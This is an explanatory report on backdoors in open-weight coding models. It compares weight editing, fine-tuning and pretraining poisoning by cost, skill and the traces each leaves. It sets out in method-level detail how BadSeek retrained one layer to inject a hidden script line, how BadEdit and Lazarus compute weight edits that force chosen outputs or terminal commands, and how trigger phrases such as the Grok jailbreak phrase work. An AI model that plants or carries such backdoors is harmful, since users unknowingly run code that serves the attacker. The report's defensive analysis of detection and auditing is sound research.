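# Backdoors in open-weight coding models: the cost, skill and traces of weight editing, fine-tuning and pretraining poisoning

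## What a coding backdoor is and how cost, skill and traces are counted

A coding model is a language model that people use to write, complete and repair software. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately adds to a model and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a fixed string or a recognisable context, such as a request for a particular kind of program. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so a customer can test it at length without finding the backdoor.

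### How a model turns text into code

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes code the same way as other text, with brackets and variable names as tokens. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen of them. Each layer combines the lists with large tables of fixed numbers, called weights, and passes the results, called activations or hidden states, to the next layer. A mechanism called attention determines how strongly each part of the input affects the calculation. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the surrounding software picks one, and the calculation repeats with that token added. A short function takes a few hundred such rounds.

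*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* is the blog post that introduced BadSeek, a coding model with one retrained layer. The post compares a model's layers to players in a game of telephone, who each receive a phrase, rework it and pass it on. A small alteration can have a large effect because, if the first player changes the phrase, the final message will be wrong even if all the others do their part correctly.

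Training sets the values of the weights. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, uses billions or trillions of words of text and code. The model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. After pretraining, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, or into an agent that edits files and runs commands over many steps. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name, describes post-training as refinement for specific tasks and as the stage where developers increasingly look for gains.

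Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset. Publishers do this during post-training, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do it too. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains small added matrices that the user can later merge into the weights.

None of these stages produces a list of rules that a reviewer could read. Banerjee, who works on the integrity of AI systems at the think tank IAPS, contrasts this with ordinary software, where developers write the instructions that determine what a program does. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, and the file users download contains only numbers.

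### A harmless example, and two things that look similar

Suppose a publisher trains a coding model to end its programs with the comment "good morning" whenever a request mentions a lighthouse. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, and the greeting is the backdoor behaviour. If the greeting appears in responses to 95 of 100 lighthouse requests, the attack success rate is 95 per cent. If it also appears in responses to 2 of 1,000 ordinary requests, the false-trigger rate is 0.2 per cent. An attacker would insert a security flaw instead of a greeting, and an auditor would calculate both rates the same way.

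A backdoor with a more common trigger tends to affect more code but is also more likely to be discovered. Banerjee describes a hypothetical coding agent that writes exploitable bugs into any codebase with signs of American origin, but thinks testing before release would probably reveal behaviour that appears so often. A rare phrase would attract less notice as a trigger, but it would affect only the code that contains it.

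Malware in model files is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. A downloaded model usually consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can hide a malicious program in the files that starts when the model is loaded. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* says insecure file formats have made such exploits fairly common in machine learning. Microsoft, in an account of its research on detecting backdoors, treats this as a familiar security risk for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. These scanners cannot detect backdoored weights, because the weights contain no program. The harm comes later, when somebody runs code that the model wrote. Running the model on one's own servers stops a hosting company from reading the user's prompts, but it does not remove the backdoor, because the weights are the same wherever they run.

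Backdoors are hard to tell apart from ordinary bugs, because coding models also write faulty code unintentionally and a planted flaw can look exactly like such a mistake. The definition of a backdoor has two parts, a condition and a purpose. An auditor can test for the condition by comparing how often a flaw appears with and without the suspected trigger, but such tests cannot establish purpose, however many are run.

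Banerjee describes what he or she calls an inadvertent backdoor, in which a model responds to a trigger that nobody planted on purpose. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted so many jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety rules) on the social network X that Grok 4, which was trained on data from X, dropped its safeguards when a prompt contained a short phrase associated with him. Under the stricter definition, which requires intent, this was an accident, though a user who encountered it would have noticed no difference from a deliberate backdoor.

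### Three routes into the weights

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to change only a small part of the weights. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) divides such changes into direct editing and editing by optimisation, and notes that model editing does not usually require retraining the whole model. A formula edit is a direct edit in which a program computes new values for chosen weights from a few examples, without ordinary training. Single-layer retraining uses ordinary gradient training, which adjusts weights in small steps as in pretraining, but changes only one layer.

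To plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, the attacker writes example requests and answers, some with the trigger and the unwanted behaviour and others normal. Training finds weights that fit both, so the attacker doesn't have to decide which weights should hold the behaviour. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) describes this as an additional training step on poisoned data before a model's public release. The attacker needs the same skills as for everyday model customisation, which many software firms already do for legitimate purposes.

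Pretraining poisoning inserts the backdoor at the start of training. An attacker writes poisoned documents, which pair a trigger with a behaviour, and these end up among the billions of ordinary documents the model learns from. One experiment implanted a simple backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents. The behaviour then has to persist through the rest of training, which Banerjee considers a weakness of this method because post-training gives the publisher several opportunities to train it out.

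Researchers have not agreed on how to separate weight editing, fine-tuning and pretraining poisoning. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classifies fine-tuning on malicious examples as data poisoning, separate from direct changes to parameters. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) groups attacks that use LoRA with edits calculated by formula, because both alter the weights. For comparing costs, it is more useful to classify attacks by the work involved: calculating changes to a few weights, doing a short training run, or writing and placing documents.

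### Publisher, re-uploader and outsider

The publisher, the organisation that trained the model and released it first, can use all three routes. It has already paid for the training run for ordinary commercial reasons, so even if the model cost millions of dollars, adding a backdoor costs only the extra examples, the staff who prepare them and the extra processor time. The publisher also decides which weights the public gets. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that a suspect model can be compared with its original only if somebody released the original. If the publisher uploads only the backdoored version, outside auditors have no clean reference model. If the poison went in during pretraining, a clean version may never have existed.

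A re-uploader takes a published model, alters it and distributes the altered copy. They can edit weights or fine-tune at low cost but cannot change the data the publisher used for pretraining. The original normally stays available for download, so an auditor can compare the two files. A re-uploader also has to persuade people to use the copy, whereas a well-known publisher already has an audience.

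An outsider can only plant text on the web and hope that a publisher collects it. Publishers gather much of their pretraining data from public pages, so *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* goes too far when it states that attackers who work through the training data require full access to it. The claim does hold for post-training data, most of which comes from private sources. Banerjee observes that an outsider cannot control whether the planted text passes the publisher's filters, is selected for training, or has the intended effect.

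Few deliberate attempts have been documented. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites, has published millions of articles written with AI web crawlers in mind, but Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. Chatbots sometimes cite the network's pages, but they find them through web search when better sources are scarce.

A backdoor in an official release does not prove that the publisher wanted it there. Spies who steal an engineer's credentials gain some of the publisher's access, and Banerjee also describes an attacker who swaps the finished weights for a poisoned copy at deployment.

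### Counting cost and skill

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A comparison of backdoors also needs to state how much compute, how many examples, and how much working time, knowledge and access each one requires.

Compute is the processor time that the backdoor adds, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). An experiment's compute can differ greatly from an attacker's. Researchers who study pretraining poisoning may have to train entire models to see its effect, while an outside attacker writes the poisoned documents and leaves the training to the model's publisher.

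The number of examples means the number of poisoned ones. It should be given with the size of the whole dataset, because 100 poisoned examples are one per cent of a set of 10,000 but a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. Working time is the hours that people spend, including failed attempts, which a report of the final successful run may leave out. A rough scale is enough for knowledge. Running a published program takes little, adapting a training method to a new model takes more, and inventing a method, which is research, takes the most. If the inventor of a backdoor releases the code, the knowledge needed to reproduce it can fall within a day. Access ranges from the public web, through downloaded weights, to a publisher's private training data and systems.

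Multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost of computing. The most relevant processors for the cases below are Nvidia's RTX A6000, an older card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes or more. In November 2026 Thunder Compute, which itself rents out processors, listed A6000 prices at four providers, from its own $0.35 an hour to $0.69 at Runpod. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported in mid-October an index of actual transactions at $2.74 an hour and a preliminary median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. Two undated price lists, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* and Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, serve as a check.

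| Price source | A6000, per hour | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder Compute, November 2026 | $0.35 to $0.69 | |
| EconoTimes, October 2026 | | $2.74 paid, $3.53 advertised |
| Runpod, undated | $0.69 | $2.89 to $4.39 |
| Lambda, undated | $1.09 | $3.29 to $4.29 |

The cost estimates below use $0.69 an hour for an A6000 and $2.74 an hour for an H100. At those rates, a day on one A6000 costs $16.56 and a day on eight H100s costs about $526. Using the advertised median would raise every H100 figure by 29 per cent, and using Lambda's price would raise the A6000 figures by 58 per cent. Prices are also changing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of processors. Errors of this size matter little here because the costs being compared range from very small sums to the price of a pretraining run.

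### Where a trace can lie

A trace is anything an investigator could use to find a backdoor or to show who put it there. Traces can come from differences between weights, the model's outputs, its internal activations, the training data, or the publisher's staff and logs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its outputs and activations, but comparing weights also requires a clean reference model. The publisher usually holds the remaining evidence.

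Subtracting one set of weights from another shows which layers changed and by how much, but not what the change does. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* plots the difference between a normal and a backdoored model but finds nothing interpretable in the plot. Harmless changes, such as a small improvement or the rounding that comes with compressing a model, also alter weights. Cruder tampering is easier to spot. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that the extra parameters some methods add make those methods detectable, and Banerjee makes a similar point about weights that somebody has set to zero or overlaid with random noise.

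A model's outputs are the easiest place to look for a backdoor, but one is also most easily missed there because a test without the trigger exercises only the normal behaviour. Two findings by Microsoft help auditors detect backdoors. Partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so an auditor need not guess it exactly, and backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that taught them the behaviour. Microsoft's scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, and the company lists insecure code among the harder cases because it can take many forms.

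A model's activations can reveal a trigger even when its final answer looks normal. In the models Microsoft examined, attention concentrated on the trigger's tokens almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Measuring this requires the model files, which come with an open-weight release but not with a paid online service.

Training data may contain the trigger and the behaviour in plain text. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could expose both at once. This would be expensive, and the auditor would need assurance that nobody had altered the dataset since training, and perhaps some idea of which misbehaviour to look for. A dataset can also be harmful even if no single document in it is. Banerjee cites experiments in which individually harmless examples taught a model conditional behaviour that none of them displayed.

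Staff and logs are the most likely source of evidence about purpose. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record its prediction error at each point. A signed record of the data and steps behind each version would let an investigator find the stage at which something changed. Access records and colleagues' testimony could then connect the change to a person. Banerjee suspects that some developers move too fast to check the records they already keep. An outsider who planted documents would not appear in the publisher's access records, so investigators would have to look instead at the websites that carried the text and whoever held the accounts there.

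## BadSeek: retraining one layer of a coding model

In February 2025 the blogger Shrivu Shankar released BadSeek, a copy of Alibaba's open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a backdoor in its first layer. Many people were then asking whether DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model from a Chinese company, was safe to use, and a common reply was that nothing could go wrong if they ran it on their own computers. Shankar, posting as sshh12 in a *Show HN* thread on the forum Hacker News, said this reply had inspired the experiment.

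Shankar demonstrated the backdoor on two tasks. When a user asks for a web page, BadSeek adds a line that loads a script from his own domain, so whoever controls the domain could run code in the browser of anyone who opens the page. When a user asks it to sort emails, it classifies messages from that domain as safe, even if their contents are suspicious. Shankar labelled the model as backdoored and let anyone try it online until March 2025, when he shut the demonstration down because of running costs. In *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, the security specialist Schneier (2025) shared the work as "scary research" but did not test the model.

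### Swapping the instruction inside the model

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that describes the role the model should play. Shankar's method makes the model behave as if it had received a system prompt that no one sent.

The harmless greeting from the previous section can illustrate the method. Suppose an operator's system prompt reads "You are a programming assistant." The attacker writes a second version that also tells the assistant to end every program with the comment "good morning", and runs it through the original model's first layer to get the hidden states that would normally go to the second layer. The attacker then trains a copy of the first layer until it produces nearly the same hidden states from the operator's plain prompt.

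The second layer receives only the first layer's output, not the text itself. If that output matches what the altered prompt would have produced, the remaining layers run as if the operator had asked for the greeting. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar describes the first layer as hallucinating an instruction that is not in the user's input. A filter on incoming prompts would not detect the substitution, because it happens inside the model.

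Shankar changed the layer through ordinary gradient training, not by editing weights by hand or calculating them from a formula. A program measured the gap between the two sets of hidden states, changed the layer's weights slightly to reduce it, and repeated this many times while every other layer stayed fixed. *Model Behavior*, an article on the technology site Hackster, describes him as "making subtle changes to the model's first layer", which could suggest that he chose certain weights and typed in new values. Shankar's own summary of his code, which refers to rewriting system prompts "at a raw parameter level", is no clearer.

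BadSeek is a fine-tune in the broad sense, because Shankar took a finished model and trained it further on a small dataset. An ordinary fine-tune teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Shankar used no example answers and instead trained the model to match target values for the internal numbers that the first layer passes to the second.

### Why one layer was enough

Shankar wanted the attack to be believable, so he required the altered model to have the same number of weights and the same vocabulary as the original, and to run on the same code. This ruled out any method that adds parts to the released files. He also wanted to leave most of the weights untouched, to preserve as much of the model's normal behaviour as possible.

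The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for the 7B model. The dimensions it lists imply that one layer holds roughly 230 million of the model's 7.6 billion weights, or about 3 per cent. Retraining one layer leaves the other 97 per cent as Alibaba released them, including nearly everything the model learned about programming.

Leaving the other layers' weights unchanged does not guarantee that the model otherwise behaves the same, because every later layer works from the first layer's output. The model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, *Backdoored Model*, lists the pairs of system prompts that Shankar used in training. The replacement prompts are generally shorter than the originals and omit some of their wording, so training pushes the layer to discard part of what an operator wrote. Every pair also adds a hidden instruction, so the layer was never trained to leave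 a prompt unchanged. Shankar told Hacker News that the model was "behaving identically to the base model in all other cases", but with this training data, only measurement could establish that.

Shankar did not need examples of bad output because the original model, Qwen2.5-Coder, could already add a particular line to a web page when instructed to. He only had to make the first layer pass on that instruction, and the rest of the model followed it as it would any other. Someone who plants a backdoor through example answers has to write or generate the flawed code first.

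This shortcut also limits the backdoor to what a short, fixed instruction would have made the original model do, and a model of this size does not follow every instruction reliably. Nothing makes the model hide the instruction, because by the second layer it looks like any other request from the operator, and this became a weakness when people tried the model.

### Half an hour of computing and a weekend of work

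Shankar reports that a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on one A6000 processor. The prompt count includes only the pairs specific to the backdoor, so it is a fair measure of the writing involved but understates the amount of training data. *Backdoored Model* lists 73 pairs of system prompts, for roles ranging from web developer to fraud detector. The training program combined each pair with many ordinary user questions from an existing collection, so the layer trained on thousands of inputs.

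Thirty minutes of computing on one GPU, at $0.69 an hour, cost about 35 cents. Runpod's undated price page, *RTX A6000*, lists lower hourly rates of $0.33 and $0.59, which would reduce the cost to about 17 or 30 cents. These sums are small because Alibaba had already paid for the expensive part, training the model on 5.5 trillion tokens.

Shankar's time cost far more than the final training run. He writes that he trained the model over a weekend. RepositoryStats' *sshh12 / llm_backdoor* (2025) dates his code repository to 30 January 2025 and counts 38 saved changes, some of which he may have made after the release. The published weights are labelled "v2", which suggests at least one earlier attempt, but he does not say how many training runs came before the successful one. If the work took 16 hours and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the labour would cost $1,600, more than 4,000 times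 the price of the final run.

The work also took more skill than a standard fine-tune, in which someone prepares example answers and runs a widely used training program without needing to know what a layer receives or passes on. Shankar had to separate one layer from the rest, record its output for one prompt, train it to produce the same output for another, and put it back without disturbing the layers above. This required a working knowledge of the model's internals and a custom training program. A capable machine-learning engineer could still do it alone, and it is less demanding than most research.

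Shankar published his code, settings and examples, so repeating the experiment on the same model takes far less skill than devising the method did. Adapting the method to a model with a different design would again require someone who understands how that model's first layer works.

### What happened when others tried it

Shankar's account mainly lacks measurements. He calls the backdoor reliable but gives no attack success rate, no false-trigger rate and no benchmark scores comparing BadSeek with the original model. The Hugging Face page lists six test prompts without any results. Readers can't tell whether the model adds the unwanted line to nearly every web page or to half of them, or whether its ordinary code got worse.

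Readers of sshh12's thread ran a few informal trials. One, computator, entered the example prompts from Shankar's post into the online demonstration and got a page with no trace of the backdoor. Another, nirui, asked for a simple login form in two slightly different ways and got the unwanted line both times. These trials confirm that the backdoor exists, but they are too few to show much about how reliable it is. Even counting them generously as three independent trials of the same thing, two successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent.

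In one of nirui's trials, the answer also revealed the backdoor. It pointed out the added line and said it was there "as per your requirement", although nirui had required no such thing. This fits the way the method works, since the later layers had received something close to an operator's request and the answer described the line as fulfilling it. A user who read the explanation would have had good reason to be suspicious, though another reader, aqme28, remarked that many programmers skip such details and simply accept the code.

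An auditor can also detect the tampering by asking BadSeek for its instructions, because, as Shankar concedes, it reveals the altered ones. Comparing the answer with the system prompt the operator actually sent takes minutes and requires neither a clean reference model nor a guess about the harmful behaviour. Shankar believes an attacker could easily train this weakness away, though he did not demonstrate it. A mismatch is still strong evidence of tampering, but a correct answer proves little because the attacker may have trained the model to give it.

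He also claims it would be nearly as easy to backdoor a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so that its visible reasoning looks harmless but its final code is malicious. He did not build such a model, and nirui's result gives some reason to think it would be difficult, because an instruction that appears in the explanation of an answer could also appear in the reasoning.

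### Testing prompts and reviewing code

Shankar doubts that large-scale testing would catch a backdoor like his, because an attacker can make it trigger only under one particular system prompt. The argument is sound, but BadSeek is a poor example of it because its training pairs cover dozens of common roles, including general programming help and the model's default system prompt. An auditor who requested a few dozen web pages under ordinary developer prompts would probably have seen the unwanted line.

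He adds that even a suspicious result might pass for a hallucination, a mistake language models make anyway. That is true of a single answer, but an auditor can give the same large set of requests to BadSeek and the original Qwen model and count the suspicious results from each. If one model's code keeps loading a script from the same unfamiliar domain and the other's never does, random error is no longer a plausible explanation.

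Most software teams would rely on code review as their defence. Shankar objects that generated code often runs before anyone reviews it, on a developer's own machine or in a test environment, and that a flaw can be as small as one wrong character in a package name. On Hacker News he mentioned the growing popularity of a setting in the code editor Cursor that lets the AI write code and run commands automatically. BadSeek's code could also run before review, but a simple automated check for unapproved domains would flag its unwanted line, which names an outside web address in plain text.

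### What a comparison of the weights reveals

Shankar also argues that nobody can tell what a difference between two sets of weights does, so an attacker could pass off a malicious change as a small improvement or as rounding from compression.

An auditor can learn more from the comparison than Shankar allows. He left 27 of the 28 layers alone to preserve the model's behaviour, so subtracting Alibaba's weights from BadSeek's should give zero in those layers. Compression normally rounds weights throughout a model, and common fine-tuning methods also change many layers, so compression would be a weak explanation for a difference confined to the first layer. A claim that the change improved the model would be harder to disprove, but the auditor would know which 3 per cent of the model to ask about.

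Auditors can now sometimes read what a weight change does, so Shankar's claim that nobody could decipher such a difference, which was reasonable in early 2025, no longer holds as a general rule. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of translating the difference between two models into words. Their strongest method finds the main directions in which the changed weights push the hidden states, estimates how each push would affect the model's output, and lists the words that become more likely. In a model they had trained to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" ranked first among more than 72,000 candidates. They also tested six backdoored models, each in an ordinary version and one designed to be harder to detect, and the method put a word related to the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of the 12 cases.

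It may still hold for BadSeek. Petrowitsch and colleagues excluded the first eight of their model's 32 layers from the scoring because their methods for reading the behaviour worked poorly there, and BadSeek changes only the first layer. They also developed a method that does use the early layers and looks for the words the changed weights respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of their five kinds of backdoor. This method sounds better suited to BadSeek, but it ranks single words. BadSeek's triggers are whole system prompts made up of common words, so the method might return only "developer" or "assistant". It also ranked the trigger just as high in harmless models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so an auditor would have to test each candidate.

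The experiments were also limited to models from one family with 4 billion weights each. None had a coding backdoor, and backdoor examples made up between 20 and 50 per cent of the training data. The team found that every method failed on some backdoors or on some models built to evade it. They recommend that auditors compare activations or outputs as well as weights.

An auditor can also use a weight difference without describing it in words. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents a monitor that tracks the main directions of the difference while the model runs and raises an alarm when an input produces values outside the range seen in normal use. The monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the answers given after a trigger in eight of nine setups and 67 per cent in the ninth, with false alarms below 1 per cent. The backdoors tested switched off a model's refusal of harmful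 requests. Because the monitor can react only once a trigger appears, it would be better at protecting a running system than at clearing a model before release.

Alibaba's original model is still public, so there is a clean reference to compare BadSeek against. Users can detect a change without studying the weights. As dijksterhuis pointed out on Hacker News, a publisher can provide a checksum, a short code computed from a file, and anyone can check whether their download matches it. Changing a single weight changes the checksum.

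A checksum doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor, because the official file is then the altered one. Another Hacker News reader, a2128, noted that rebuilding a clean model from the training data could cost millions of dollars, that differences in hardware and software would probably prevent an exact match, and that copyright law discourages companies from publishing the data. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor on models' weights alone, without subtracting a base model's. It caught every trigger in some models but did little better than chance in others.

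## Edits computed by formula: PoisonGPT, BadEdit and BadEngram

Shankar trained BadSeek's first layer in many small steps, whereas a formula edit calculates the new weights directly. A program works out what one part of the model returns for a chosen input, compares that with the output the editor wants, and solves for the weight change that removes the difference. Researchers developed the technique to correct outdated facts in a language model without retraining it.

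### A layer as a lookup table

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies a token's list of numbers by one matrix and then, after a simple intermediate step, by another. Model editing rests on the assumption that the first matrix produces a key k, a list of numbers that identifies what the text is about, and that the second matrix, W, returns the value v stored under that key, so that v = Wk. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Apple's chief executive, where the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value leads the model to "Tim Cook".

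To change what W returns for one key, the editor adds a matrix ΔW, so that W′ = W + ΔW. The simplest choice is

ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where v* is the value the editor wants. The bracket holds the gap between the wanted and the current value, and kᵀ limits the correction to inputs whose keys resemble k.

A two-by-two matrix illustrates this. Suppose a model has learned that the lighthouse in an invented town is red and the harbour wall is white. The lighthouse has the key (1, 0), the wall has the key (0, 1), and W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The first number in each value measures support for "red" and the second measures support for "white". The lighthouse's key returns the value (3, 1), so the model answers "red". The wall's key returns (1, 2), so the model answers "white".

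An editor who wants a white lighthouse might choose (1, 3) as the new value. The gap is (−2, 2), which gives ΔW the rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and W′ the rows (1, 1) and (3, 2). The lighthouse's key now returns (1, 3), and the wall's key still returns (1, 2). Every column of ΔW is a multiple of (−2, 2), which makes it a rank-one matrix. An edit that covers several keys adds several such matrices together, so its rank rises with the number of keys but is still low for a matrix with thousands of rows.

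The wall kept its colour because its key doesn't overlap with the lighthouse's, but real keys do overlap. If the lighthouse door is also red and has the key (0.6, 0.8), the old matrix returns (2.6, 2.2) for it, which means red. The new matrix returns (1.4, 3.4), which means white, so the edit has unintentionally changed the door's colour too.

Li and colleagues use a formula that limits this damage:

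ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys of all the examples, R contains the gaps, and C summarises the layer's keys on ordinary text. C shrinks the correction for keys that are common in ordinary text, so the formula works best on rare inputs. If the lighthouse's key has strength c in C and overlaps with no other keys, the edit closes 1/(1 + c) of the gap. That is the whole gap when the key never occurs in ordinary text (c = 0), and a tenth of it when c is 9.

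### PoisonGPT changed one fact

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to change a fact in GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, under a publisher name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter, to demonstrate a risk in how people obtain models.

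PoisonGPT was not strictly a backdoor, because its only trigger was the question itself. Anyone who asked about the moon landing could have noticed the error. A re-uploader also has to get people to download the altered copy, and PoisonGPT used a lookalike name for this, which took no technical skill.

### BadEdit added a trigger

Li and colleagues adapted fact editing to insert backdoors. They assumed that the attacker re-uploads an edited copy of a model and passes it off as a good general-purpose model.

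A trigger is harder to edit in than a fact because it has to work in any sentence, and the model represents the same word differently depending on the text around it, so no single key stands for it. In BadEdit, Li and colleagues therefore took a separate key from each of 15 example texts that contained the trigger. They ran a short numerical search for the value that would make the model give the attacker's answer, then used the formula to calculate changes to three neighbouring layers. To protect the model's normal behaviour, they also ran the same texts without the trigger through the procedure, paired with correct answers, so the method uses up to 30 texts rather than the advertised 15.

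BadEdit's main tests used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). The table shows attack success rates in per cent, before and after further training of the backdoored model on clean data.

| Task | Answer the trigger forces | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT2-XL, retrained | GPT-J, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | "Negative" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.34 |
| Topic of news stories | "Sports" | 99.95 | 100 | 99.91 | 85.13 |
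| A person's mother tongue | "Hungarian" | 99.84 | 99.97 | 99.92 | 99.85 |
| Opinion on a topic | A stock phrase of dislike | 96.40 | 96.92 | 82.50 | 84.39 |

None of the four tasks involved writing code.

Side effects were small. Without the trigger, accuracy on the target tasks changed by at most about one percentage point, and GPT2-XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5 to 44.3. Some of these results are weak evidence, because without examples in the prompt the clean GPT2-XL classified only 57.8 per cent of film reviews correctly, and guessing would score about 50. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored 86.12 per cent before the edit and 86.08 after, which is better evidence. The closest measure of a false-trigger rate comes from the opinion task, where the edit changed the sentiment of 0.63 per cent of GPT2-XL's ordinary replies and 1.88 per cent of GPT-J's.

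The edit took 120 seconds for GPT2-XL and 380 seconds for GPT-J on one A100, an older data-centre processor than the H100. Even at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the edits would cost 9 and 29 cents. These times leave out some preparation. The summary of ordinary text, C, came from 100,000 passages that earlier researchers had already processed and shared, and the choice of layers also drew on earlier research. Anyone repeating the experiment on the same models can reuse this work, but editing a recent coding model requires redoing it, which takes a fair understanding of the model's internals.

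BadEdit compares its edit with fine-tuning all of GPT2-XL's weights. Given the same 15 examples, fine-tuning took 200 seconds, reached a success rate of 73.65 per cent and cut the question-answering score by about a quarter. Raising the success rate above 99 per cent took 67,349 examples and 2.2 hours, and the question-answering score fell by at least as much. A comparison today would favour editing less, because an attacker would now probably use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed during training.

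The method also worked on three newer models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Li and colleagues summarise the success rates as above 95 per cent, but their results include 91.59 per cent for Llama-2-7B on the mother-tongue task. The largest model needed more examples than GPT2-XL to reach a similar rate.

### From a fixed answer to a coding habit

Editing a fact links one subject to one answer, and BadEdit links one trigger to one answer, whatever text surrounds the trigger. Making a model routinely write insecure code is more complicated, because the trigger may be a kind of project that users describe in many ways, and the code has to fit whatever program the user wants. For example, a missing check on user input looks different in every codebase.

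BadEdit's results give reason to doubt that a formula edit can go this far. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model had to answer "Bad" instead of "Negative", the success rate fell from 100 per cent to 61 for GPT2-XL and 58 for GPT-J. Much of the backdoor was tied to a particular word, even though the meaning was the same. Rewording the prompt but keeping the answer left the success rate at 82 per cent or more. Common English words were also weaker triggers than rare ones, with success rates of 86 to 92 per cent against 94 to 100. Li and colleagues suspect that a model has learned common words too thoroughly for an edit to attach them to a new output, and the term C in the formula would also make common words weaker triggers. The same would apply to a trigger made of ordinary software vocabulary.

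In the opinion task, however, the edit targeted only the opening phrase of a reply, and GPT2-XL followed that phrase with increasingly biased remarks, some of them racist, that were not in the examples. A model tends to continue in the same manner as the text so far, so forcing a short opening can affect a longer text. The same could happen in code, but the replies in this test were at most 30 tokens long, shorter than most useful functions.

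In October 2025 the security company Synacktiv described a threat model for coding backdoors. Its hypothetical attacker wants to use a small weight edit, without full retraining, to make an open model with 7 to 12 billion weights write insecure code whenever a chosen word appears in a coding prompt. This is the right target to test, but a threat model doesn't show how often the attack would work.

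The best measurements are for a simpler behaviour, running a fixed command. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that makes an AI agent issue a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appears anywhere in its working text. Lazarus changes individual neurons in the model's last feed-forward block. A neuron corresponds to one entry in the key and the column of W which that entry multiplies, so it both responds to the input and adds to the output. Many neurons are dormant, meaning they almost never respond to anything. Lazarus rewrites a few of these to respond to the trigger, and each one forces a single token of the command.

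In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built to work at a computer's command line, Zeng and colleagues changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that block, using 23 recorded sessions. The command then appeared in 98.8 per cent of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. With 2,405 recorded sessions, the success rate rose to 99.7 per cent. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to backdoor, with a success rate of 51 per cent using 23 sessions and 83.7 per cent using 2,393. This does not fit well with Zeng and colleagues' claim that it is "equally vulnerable". All these figures come from a version that calculates the new weights by formula and then refines them with a few hundred steps of gradient training, so they only partly show what the formula can do alone.

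Lazarus shows that a small edit can make a coding agent do something harmful under a chosen condition, and an agent with permission to run commands may do it before anyone checks. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which the agent repaired a server normally for three turns, then encountered the trigger and issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. The command is the same string every time, and the edit needs roughly one neuron per token of it. The method therefore suits inserting an unwanted command or a reference to a particular package, but not a flaw that has to take a new form in each program. Ordinary training can learn from many varied examples and remains the better-supported way to produce that kind of flaw.

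### BadEngram and the component it targets

BadEdit and Lazarus both alter feed-forward blocks, which nearly all language models have. An attack on a less common component would threaten fewer models. On 13 October 2026, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, an AI security company, published "BadEngram: A New Attack Surface in Open-Weight AI Models". The Datatech Times covered it the next day in *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026).

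The name suggests that the component is Engram, a memory table that DeepSeek researchers proposed in January 2026. A model with such a table looks up stored lists of numbers for short sequences of tokens, so the table is more literally a key-value store than a feed-forward block is. If BadEngram rewrites entries in it, the attack would work only on models that have one, and anyone with a clean copy could see which entries had changed and use them to narrow down the trigger. This reading rests on the name alone, so BadEngram is weak evidence on whether an edit can give a model a coding habit.

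### AI agents can now do the editing

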